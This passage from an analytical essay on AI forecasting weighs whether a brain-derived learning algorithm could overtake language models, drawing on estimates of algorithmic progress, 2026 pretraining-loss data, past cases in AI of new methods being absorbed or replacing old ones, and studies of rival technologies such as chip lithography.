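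This seems to favour companies with large computers, which can test an idea at the scale where its advantage appears, but that scale may no longer be expensive. One study that Gundlach and colleagues cite estimated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ operations. At the mid-2025 price given earlier, a run of that size costs about $7, and one of 10²² costs about $7,000. A university laboratory could easily discover the transformer today. Forethought similarly argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a terrible implementation of it in 2026 would obviously beat an LSTM. The largest companies therefore have a decisive advantage only if the next algorithm's superiority doesn't appear until runs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If Byrnes is right that a brain-derived algorithm needs about 2 × 10²² operations to reach human level,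 its superiority should appear well before that.

A brain-derived algorithm might also do something that language models can't do at all. The compute-equivalent gain is undefined if the old method can't reach the required performance with any amount of computation. If a small system learned a new trade from a few weeks of practice and no language model could, researchers would notice the difference without fitting curves, provided they gave it the right test. These experiments measure text prediction, and a system that started out knowing nothing and learned by acting would probably predict web text worse than a language model trained with little compute. Researchers who judged it by text prediction could overlook a very good algorithm, however large their computers.

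### How much the core algorithm has improved since the transformer

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) uses these results to argue that developers have improved the core learning algorithm surprisingly little. He guesses that the gain since 2018 is about tenfold, or roughly 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and the corrected balance between network size and the amount of training text. Mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network, account for a factor of two or three. Five other changes together add less than 1.5-fold, and he allows about twofold for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues did not study.

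Byrnes attributes most other progress to better data, methods that let models process longer passages, and engineering that uses more of the chips' capacity. Gains from this engineering are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. A commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity, a difference of less than twofold. Much of the engineering had only kept efficiency from falling as the computers grew. Byrnes puts RLVR in a separate category because he thinks efficiency is the wrong measure for it.

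As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes thinks this 600-fold saving might combine factors of six from cheaper hardware, five from the core algorithm, 2.5 from engineering and eight from better data. He did not test this breakdown, but a later experiment supports the emphasis on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, so they could have missed improvements that appear only at larger scale.

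Byrnes admits that he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model. His estimate for the core algorithm also depends on what he counts as part of it. One reader objected that RLVR should be included, because a small model with RLVR can match a much larger one without it. Gundlach pointed out in the discussion that his team's study ends in 2023 and leaves out several later advances that he considers important.

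Byrnes cares about this history because it might show how a new paradigm would develop. One view is that researchers quickly get close to the best possible efficiency at whatever they are trying to do. The other is that efficiency improves by orders of magnitude through many small discoveries, which take thousands of person-years. If language models fit the first view, a brain-derived algorithm might also need little refinement once it worked, which would support his forecast of a short final stage of development. He thinks the case for a sudden rise is even stronger than this comparison suggests, because such a system would be cheap enough for researchers to try many versions quickly.

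The weakness of this argument is that Byrnes starts counting after the transformer. Neural networks were already predicting text before 2017, and on the reconstruction above, replacing the LSTM had brought a several-hundredfold improvement by 2023. The first brain-derived algorithm that works might be at the same early stage as the LSTM, with an equally large improvement still to find. Nobody can tell in advance which stage a new algorithm is at. If Byrnes's tenfold figure is about right, though, a much better algorithm could easily overcome the advantage language models have gained from years of work on their core algorithm. Their lead in data would still matter, unless the new algorithm could learn without it.

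### The fast progress of 2026

Evidence from the companies suggests much faster improvement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022, so these far more capable models used less than five times as much.

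Scale-dependence can't explain that. A fivefold increase in a transformer's computation would less than double its advantage over an LSTM, according to the exponents in Gundlach's experiment. Something other than larger training runs must have improved a great deal. The figure may leave out some computation, since developers often count only the computation used to train a model, not the computation used by larger models to generate its training data. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

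In November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of its models on company code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

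Larger computers could account for much of this improvement. Gundlach's experiment gives a scaling exponent for transformers, though it may not hold for code. At that exponent, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven times as much computation if perfect prediction were possible, and about 130 times as much if 0.5 of the loss were unavoidable. A computing budget that grew fourfold a year would grow about 130-fold in three and a half years. We therefore can't tell from the loss record alone how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

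The sudden change of pace may also reflect a backlog of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, on much bigger computers. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate but far below the pace since February. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI had little held-out code to test on, and it may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens.

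Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. In December, researchers at METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use many tokens of output, which the loss on a single next token doesn't measure (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The loss also doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among openly available reasoning models, scores at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

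Reasoning training may explain some of the acceleration in capability scores. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each rate then stayed about steady. If both companies were adopting the same method at different times, each acceleration came from one large idea and would not necessarily lead to further acceleration.

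### What the estimates measure

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using the phrase "algorithmic progress" for different things. For example, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) found that the least computation needed to match a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This catch-up progress includes the savings from training a small model on a larger one's output. Because it makes existing abilities easier to reproduce, it helps followers more than it helps the leader reach new ones. Epoch AI's best guess for all improvements to training is 10-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

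| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The core algorithm after the transformer | 2018 to early 2026 | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes, on easy tests at 10¹⁹ operations | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction compared with an LSTM, with growing budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction in published results | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
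| Epoch AI | All training, including data and reinforcement learning | Recent years | 10-fold |
| Scher | The cheapest model at a given level of ability | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The choice of baseline matters less for estimates that companies make every year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. Had it tested both methods at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Budgets don't grow enough in one year for scale-dependence to inflate the estimate much, whereas a comparison with the LSTM includes a decade of growth.

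Byrnes and Kaplan can therefore both be right. Better data and reinforcement learning could have made language models much more capable while the core algorithm improved only slowly. The source of the improvement doesn't affect when language models reach AGI, as long as it also closes the remaining gaps. None of the estimates shows that it will, because they measure only text prediction or benchmark scores.

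Byrnes's argument about a sudden rise depends heavily on the source of the gains. If OpenAI's researchers lowered the loss in 2026 by finding large improvements to the core algorithm, then a huge and well-funded field had missed those improvements for eight years after the transformer, and a brain-derived algorithm might also need a long period of refinement. If the loss fell because of larger computers and a backlog of modest ideas, the drop doesn't count against his argument. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which would count against the view that researchers had already found most of them. Companies could settle much of this by training a small model with their 2026 methods and GPT-4's original budget, then publishing its loss on the same text.

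## New ideas in AI that were absorbed and new ideas that replaced what came before

The fifth premise of the head-start argument is that developers of language models will absorb useful new ideas. If someone discovered a brain-derived algorithm, the argument goes, these developers would add it to their existing models, and the first AGI would still be a language model. AI researchers have encountered powerful new ideas several times since 2010. In some cases they kept the old system and improved it, and in others they replaced it.

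One way to tell whether an old paradigm absorbed a new idea or was replaced by it is to check how much of the old system's core algorithm, trained weights, data, hardware and staff skills is still in use after the change. If nearly all of it is, the paradigm absorbed the idea, and if little more than the data is, the idea replaced the paradigm. The core algorithm matters most. Weights are a weaker sign because developers often train a new generation from scratch even when their methods haven't changed, so the test for weights should be whether developers could have started from the old ones.

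### Four additions to language models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model hold more knowledge without doing more computation per token. Google researchers published the modern version in January 2017, as part of a recurrent network (one that reads text a word at a time), and later moved it into the transformer. In February 2024, seven years after the paper, Google confirmed that a leading model, Gemini 1.5, used the design. By then, hardly anyone used the recurrent networks it was originally made for.

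Reinforcement learning from human feedback was absorbed into language models in about five years. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between pairs of short video clips to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in early 2022 and to ChatGPT that November. People compare the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, starting from its pre-trained weights, to produce answers that the second network scores highly. For GPT-3, this reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much computation as pre-training.

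Reasoning went from a prompting technique to a training method in less than three years. In January 2022 researchers at Google showed that large models solve more problems when the prompt leads them to write out their steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a model it had released a month earlier.

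State-space layers such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, change more of the network. A transformer's attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length. A state-space layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, which takes much less computation for long texts but makes it harder to retrieve an exact detail. Within four months AI21 Labs released a hybrid called Jamba, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Nvidia and IBM later released their own hybrids. Most companies with leading models keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell how widely the idea has spread. The hybrids still learn by predicting text, using the same data and chips as transformers.

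### Stockfish and the neural chess engines

Chess has the best-documented case of an established program absorbing a challenger's main idea. The Stockfish engine used to combine two hand-built parts. A search procedure called alpha-beta examined tens of millions of positions a second and skipped lines of play that couldn't affect the choice of move. An evaluation function scored each position using chess concepts that experts had written into the program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) reported a 100-game match in which Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, running on Google's own chips, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

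Volunteers built an open version, Leela Chess Zero. In 2019 it became the first neural engine to win the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating Stockfish 53.5–46.5. The title then changed hands several times. Stockfish won it back in July 2020 by the same score, still using its hand-built evaluation rather than a neural network. That result was weak evidence of which engine was better, because Stockfish won 23 games and Leela 16, and two equal engines would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time.

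In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small neural network that Yu Nasu had invented two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It scores positions in place of the hand-built function, and it can run quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the calculation. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the new version won 24,193 of 60,000 games against the old evaluation, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a gain of 93 points in Elo, the usual measure of chess strength, and corresponds to an expected score of 63% per game, counting a draw as half a win.

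Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported that the new version of Stockfish examined only about half as many positions per second. More accurate evaluation of those positions more than made up for the slower search. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put the next full release about 130 Elo points above the one before it. Stockfish has won every championship final since.

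Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and its volunteers' testing system, and it still ran on ordinary processors. For three years the developers also kept the old evaluation alongside the new one. They removed the old one in 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker, according to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. So Stockfish absorbed the neural network, which then completely replaced one of the engine's two main parts. Stockfish has continued to benefit from its challenger, Leela, whose developers supplied billions of evaluated positions for training Stockfish 14. A Leela network also rescored all the training positions for Stockfish 19, which came out in September 2026.

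Stockfish could do this because its search works with anything that turns a position into a number, so a neural network could supply that number. Even so, AlphaZero's own network was far too slow for an ordinary processor, and it took a separate invention and nearly three years to give Stockfish a neural evaluation. Leela's developers also helped by giving their data away. Byrnes expects researchers to publish the crucial work on brain-like algorithms openly too, which would make those algorithms easier to absorb. It's much less clear that such an algorithm would fit into a language model.

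### Three takeovers

Until 2012, the best programs for recognising images relied on features that people had designed, such as rules for describing the edges around a point. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and made an error when none of their five guesses was right. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and 25.8% in 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional neural network from the University of Toronto, cut the error rate to 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), records that the vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks in 2013. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6%, compared with about 5% for a trained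 person.

Yann LeCun used convolutional networks to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, 23 years before AlexNet. Nobody entered a deep network in the first two ImageNet contests, so nobody knows how far the approach trailed before 2012. LeCun and two other pioneers later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" it. Convolutional networks had also lacked a million labelled photographs and fast graphics cards. AlexNet took less than a week to train on two gaming cards, which is close to the hardware Byrnes imagines for brain-like AGI.

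Machine translation replaced its main method twice in quick succession. Phrase-based systems learned matching phrases from translated texts and combined them into sentences. Neural networks at first assisted these systems. After 2003, researchers often used them to rank candidate translations, as *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes.

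In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained neural networks to translate on their own. The networks scored 34.8 from English to French on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. The same kind of network scored 36.5 when it only ranked a phrase-based system's candidate translations, and the best existing system scored 37.0. A reader judging by these results would have concluded that neural networks were a useful addition to the old method. English to German looked similar when *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) listed single neural systems at 16.8 to 19.0 and the best phrase-based system at 20.7.

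By September 2016, neural systems had overtaken phrase-based ones. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported scores of 24.6 for English to German and 39.0 for English to French. In human ratings across six language pairs, the network closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between Google's existing phrase-based system and human translators. Neural systems had trailed because they were slow, mishandled rare words and sometimes left out part of a sentence. Google's engineers solved these problems by using a deeper network, splitting rare words into pieces and running the system on special chips.

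That network was recurrent. Nine months later, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced a replacement, the transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, using about as much training computation as the recurrent network that had scored 24.6. A smaller version scored 27.3 with a seventh of the computation. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote both Google papers. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) included Google's recurrent translator as its only recurrent network and noted that it was less accurate than the transformer.

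The transformer hardly trailed existing systems, but its central mechanism, attention, had already been used for about three years as an addition to recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and discarded the recurrent network. Both takeovers in translation therefore began as absorption. This weakens the fifth premise, because an idea that is successfully absorbed may mature within the incumbent method and later replace it. RLVR is now an addition to pre-trained language models. If it ever worked well from random weights, developers might drop the pre-training.

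### Methods and firms

The table applies the test to all eight cases.

| Change | Core algorithm | Old weights | Data | Hardware | Staff skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Kept | Partly reusable | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Human feedback | Kept, with an extra stage | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Reasoning through RLVR | Kept, with an extra stage | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| State-space hybrids | Mostly kept | Partly reusable | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept |
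| NNUE in Stockfish | Search kept, evaluation replaced | Hand-tuned values dropped by 2023 | Mostly new | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Convolutional networks | Replaced | Discarded | Kept | Graphics cards added | Many obsolete |
| Neural translation | Replaced | Discarded | Kept | New chips | Many obsolete |
| Transformer | Network replaced, training method kept | Discarded | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept |

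Outside chess, the old data stayed useful every time a new method replaced an old one. Photographs that people had labelled and sentences they had translated for earlier methods were just as good for training later ones. Companies that build language models could therefore expect to keep some of their lead even if their algorithm became obsolete, unless its successor needed far less data.

Leading companies also benefited from the changes. Google replaced its own translation method twice in about a year and stayed in front. The AlexNet team were outsiders, but Google bought their company in 2013, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, led Google's 2014 work on neural translation. Incumbent firms therefore did much better than incumbent methods, which lost all three contests. Still, being first with a method didn't guarantee a lasting lead. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to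 make the first hugely popular chatbot. The distinction between firms and methods also matters for entrenched technologies outside AI.

### Alexander's family tree

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander uses his family tree of AI methods to ask which branch would be the most recent common ancestor of today's models and the first AGI. Developers would have to give up more if that ancestor were older. After the transformer, the latest branches are human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If the ancestor were the reasoning models of 2024, developers could keep almost everything. If it were deep learning, they would lose the transformer and its weights but keep their chips and most of their expertise. If the cortex doesn't learn by anything like the weight adjustment used in deep learning, the ancestor might be as old as the 1950s.

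The tree is a good guide to how much work a replacement would take, but it makes absorption look harder than it is. Engineers can move an idea from one method to another, even though species on distant branches can't exchange organs. For example, mixture-of-experts layers came from recurrent networks, and Stockfish's neural evaluation came from programs for a different game.

Alexander also argues that new paradigms have mattered mainly when an old one had stopped improving with more computing power. This fits his forecast that companies would get past a stall in language models within months and that progress would then resume where it had stopped.

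Image recognition partly supports him. Progress with hand-designed features had nearly stalled, with the best error falling by only 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. The idea behind AlexNet was already decades old, and most of the field switched to it within a year of AlexNet's success. Reasoning models support him too. While OpenAI's pretraining loss was stalled after GPT-4, the company got large gains from reasoning, an idea that was already more than two years old. DeepSeek matched the approach four months after o1.

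These cases involved copying something that plainly worked, but making an unproven idea work took longer. Google took two years to turn a promising experiment in neural translation into a better product, and Stockfish took nearly three to benefit from AlphaZero's success. Even though companies now have far more computing power, a few months is probably too optimistic an estimate for a challenger that still trails. A second year of validation and scaling would help language models a little, as in the earlier worked example.

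The transformer counts against another part of his argument, that companies won't risk a new paradigm while the old one is still improving. Google's researchers replaced their recurrent translator when it had just set records. But the experiment was cheap, since the best transformer took three and a half days to train on eight chips. A company would be more reluctant to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. If Byrnes is right that a brain-derived algorithm would need very little computation, cost would not be an obstacle.

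All these cases are also successes. Researchers tried many other ideas that neither improved the old method nor replaced it, so the record can show how long a good idea takes to spread but not how often a promising one turns out to be good. If progress in language models stalls, companies could turn to LeCun's world models straight away because early versions exist, whereas somebody would still have to discover the cortex's algorithm before companies could try it.

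### Which parts of the brain's algorithm would fit

Some parts of a brain-derived system have an obvious place in a language model. The drives that Byrnes assigns to the hypothalamus and brainstem could supply the score in reinforcement learning, as human feedback does now. A memory for particular events could connect to the harness. One reader of *Foom and Doom 1* called a system that is still largely a language model, with a few additions, "LLM++".

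The cortex's learning algorithm would be much harder to add. In the discussion under his 2026 essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. To understand eigenvectors, you first need to understand matrices and how to multiply them. A person spends weeks learning this, and their brain changes throughout, so a sentence that was gibberish in the first week makes sense in the fourth. A language model's weights stay fixed, so it has to make sense of the textbooks again each time it produces a token, in a number of steps limited by its layers. He thinks notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to process them in the same way as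 the textbooks.

His main opponent agrees that current models would fail but thinks further scaling could plausibly fix this. Each token the model writes can carry the result of one round of processing into the next, so the number of steps isn't really limited to the number of layers. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that it can quickly understand, and to try another when one fails. The opponent also doubts that automating AI research requires learning on this scale, since models already know the relevant fields. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, which would be expensive. A smaller version with a less important subject might be affordable, and success would be strong evidence that language models don't need a different way of learning.

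If they do need one, developers could try to install the cortex's learning rule in an existing model. The rule would keep adjusting the pre-trained weights while the model worked, so the company would keep its most expensive asset. But weights produced by one learning procedure may be a poor starting point for another. The cortex's rule may also depend on how the cortex is wired, in which case a transformer would be the wrong kind of network for it. Developers could instead run a separate brain-like learner and have the language model answer questions and write code for it. By the test above, that would be closer to replacement, because the new system would do the learning and use the language model as a tool.

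### If a hybrid arrives first

Suppose that in 2031 a company adds a learning rule copied from the cortex to its best language model, and the resulting system masters unfamiliar jobs as well as a capable adult. Believers in the head start would say they had been right, because the system began as a language model, used the company's weights, data and chips, and had one more idea added to it, as earlier models had with human feedback and reasoning. Byrnes could also say he had been right, because language models had failed to reach AGI until someone discovered how the cortex learns, and he had called them "the wrong algorithm class" in *Foom & Doom 1*.

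The company could also test which side had the better claim by using the new learning rule to train a system from random weights, without the language model. If that system also reached AGI, perhaps a little later, the language model had only saved time. If it learned almost nothing, and the language model without the rule was still useful for most work, it would be more accurate to say that the language model had absorbed the rule. If both parts turned out to be essential, as search and evaluation are in a chess engine, neither side would have won.

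The same ambiguity affects any estimate of the odds. In the worked example, language models had an 80% chance of being able to reach AGI through incremental work. Suppose that 50 of those 80 points come from cases where today's methods are enough, and 30 from cases where developers must absorb something as important as the cortex's learning rule. Someone who doesn't count those 30 as wins would put the chance that language models arrive first at about 38% instead of 60%, even though they expect the same events as someone who does.

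## Late-starting technologies against entrenched ones

AI's past changes of method all come from one young field, and other industries have longer records of new technologies challenging established ones. But anyone can pick an example to support either side, since aircraft replaced ocean liners while ultrasound never replaced X-rays. Studies that compare many technologies are a better place to start.

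### Whether progress follows an S-curve

Business writers often picture a technology's progress as an S-curve, slow while engineers are still learning, fast once they understand the technology, and slow again near its limit. A new technology is supposed to start below the established one, overtake it once and stay ahead. If so, an established technology whose curve has flattened must be close to its end.

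In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis checked this picture against the performance records of 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance improved in irregular steps rather than smooth curves. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times, while others never did. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead after almost two decades. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues proposed a forecasting model called Step And Wait.

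A plateau is therefore weak evidence that language models have reached a limit. But regaining a lost lead matters little in a race to a fixed threshold, because a brain-derived system that was ahead only in the year it reached AGI would still have reached it first.

### Christensen's examples, checked one by one

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed the best-known theory of how late starters win. In his account, leading firms improve their products for their best customers until the products do more than most people need. A newcomer then sells something simpler and cheaper to customers the leaders neglect, improves it, and takes over the main market. Byrnes similarly expects a brain-derived algorithm to look inferior for most of its development.

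King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, tested the theory on 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. They surveyed and interviewed about 80 experts, more than half of them academics, and did not mention the theory until the end of each conversation. The table shows how many cases fitted each part of the theory.

| Part of the theory | Cases that fit | Share |
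|---|---|---|
| Leading firms were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Leading firms could have responded but failed to | 47 | 61% |
| Leading firms lost substantial market share | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

If the four parts were unrelated, we would still expect four or five complete matches by chance. The study found seven, which is hardly more, so it gives little reason to think the parts form a single process.

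The 62% figure is more useful here. Christensen chose these cases to illustrate newcomers winning, yet more than a third of the established firms kept their position. The success rate among all newcomers must be lower, but this sample can't show how much lower. Many of the verdicts also rest on one expert's opinion. Where the leaders survived, the old and new products often served different customers or sold side by side. In *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021) likewise advise managers that they need not choose one technology over the other.

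### How often progress jumps

A late starter could also win by leaping ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such leaps in 38 trends and measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a 95-year jump.

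Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that stood clearly outside the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. That share is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the events are not all independent. In AI, the investigation found no jump of even ten years in computer chess from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared.

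Single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, jumped often, but none of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a jump equal to a century of progress. Progress toward AGI is more like the second kind of trend, because AGI requires competence across all cognitive work, but six trends are too few to rule out a jump that large.

Grace (2020), who led the work, noticed that jumps often mark the start of faster progress. Of the fifteen trends that sped up or slowed down sharply, fourteen did so at least once at the same time as a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a brain-derived system that suddenly passed language models would probably keep improving quickly, as Byrnes expects.

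Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a new technology that was qualitatively better than the old one. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A principle copied from the cortex could be a similar surprise, but neuroscientists have no agreed theory of the cortex to work from, as physicists had for fission.

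### Ten transitions in chip-making equipment

Some new technologies replace old ones within a few years, while others take decades. To find out why, Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. A machine sends light or another beam through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a chemical that changes where the beam strikes it, and a finer pattern makes a better chip.

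Toolmakers brought ten new generations of lithography machines to market between 1972 and 2009. Each generation could already print finer patterns than the leading machine when it went on sale, and customers knew this and wanted finer patterns. Adner and Kapoor measured how many years each generation took to outsell the old leader. They attribute the differences to whether the new machines needed new masks and resists and how much the old machines could still improve.

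| | Old machines could improve little | Old machines could improve a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer could use existing masks and resists | 4 cases, 3 years on average | 1 case, 7 years |
| Newcomer needed major advances in them | 2 cases, neither took over | 3 cases, more than 11 years on average, one never took over |

One of the slow cases was machines that used 248-nanometre light, which went on sale in 1988 and took eleven years to take the lead. Chemists first had to invent a resist that reacted strongly enough to the new light without blurring the pattern. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask let the older machines print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500, which raised the standard the new machines had to beat.

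The two technologies that failed against weak incumbents were electron-beam and X-ray lithography. Both were still waiting for better resists when a third technology arrived that could use the existing ones, and it took over quickly. A new technology can thus lose to another newcomer even when the incumbent is nearly finished. Similarly, LeCun's world models or Chollet's program search could take over from language models before a brain-derived algorithm does.

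The study explains all ten cases, but this is weak evidence because Adner and Kapoor judged an old machine's room for improvement largely by how much it later improved, which nobody could have known at the time. The sample also leaves out technologies that never went on sale, such as ion-beam lithography. All the newcomers in the sample had already been invented, and they beat the incumbent on the main measure on the first day of sale. No brain-derived algorithm has been invented yet, and none has beaten language models, so these waiting times provide no evidence about how long it will take to discover one.

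### Optical lithography and its moving limit

Experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, explains why they kept being wrong. The smallest feature that a machine can print is:

R = k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes the size of the lens, and k depends mostly on the mask, the resist and the manufacturing process. In the late 1970s, experts took k to be 1, the largest usable NA to be 0.167, and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). That gave a limit of 1.44 microns.

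The figure for the lens depended on how much depth of focus chipmakers wanted, although it looked like a physical limit. A larger lens prints finer lines but has a shorter depth of focus, equal to 0.5 × λ ÷ NA². Chipmakers wanted that depth to be at least three times R, which, with k at 1, limits NA to about 0.167 at any wavelength. When they learned to work with a depth equal to R, the same formula allowed an NA of 0.5.

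| Change | k | NA | Smallest feature at 0.24 microns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger lenses and more precise chipmakers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.48 microns |
| Better masks and resists, in laboratories | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The supposed limit therefore fell sixfold without any change in the wavelength, and rival technologies had to print finer features to compete. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 an X-ray machine would have had to reach about 0.1 microns to replace optical ones. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

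Older technologies have also improved in other industries when newer ones threatened them. Henderson cites earlier research on home iceboxes, which got much better once electric refrigerators appeared, and on gas lighting, which improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's electric company.

In 1994 industry experts again expected a replacement at the leading edge, this time within three or four years, but it took 25. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, entered mass production in 2019, years later than planned (Hogan 2019, *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is*). According to *EUV Lithography*, Hiroo Kinoshita had demonstrated it in 1986, and researchers originally called it soft-X-ray projection lithography. The eventual replacement was therefore a relative of the X-ray method. EUV machines can print features of 13 nanometres,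 which the older light sources cannot, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Chipmakers still use them only for the most critical layers and print the rest with older machines, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*.

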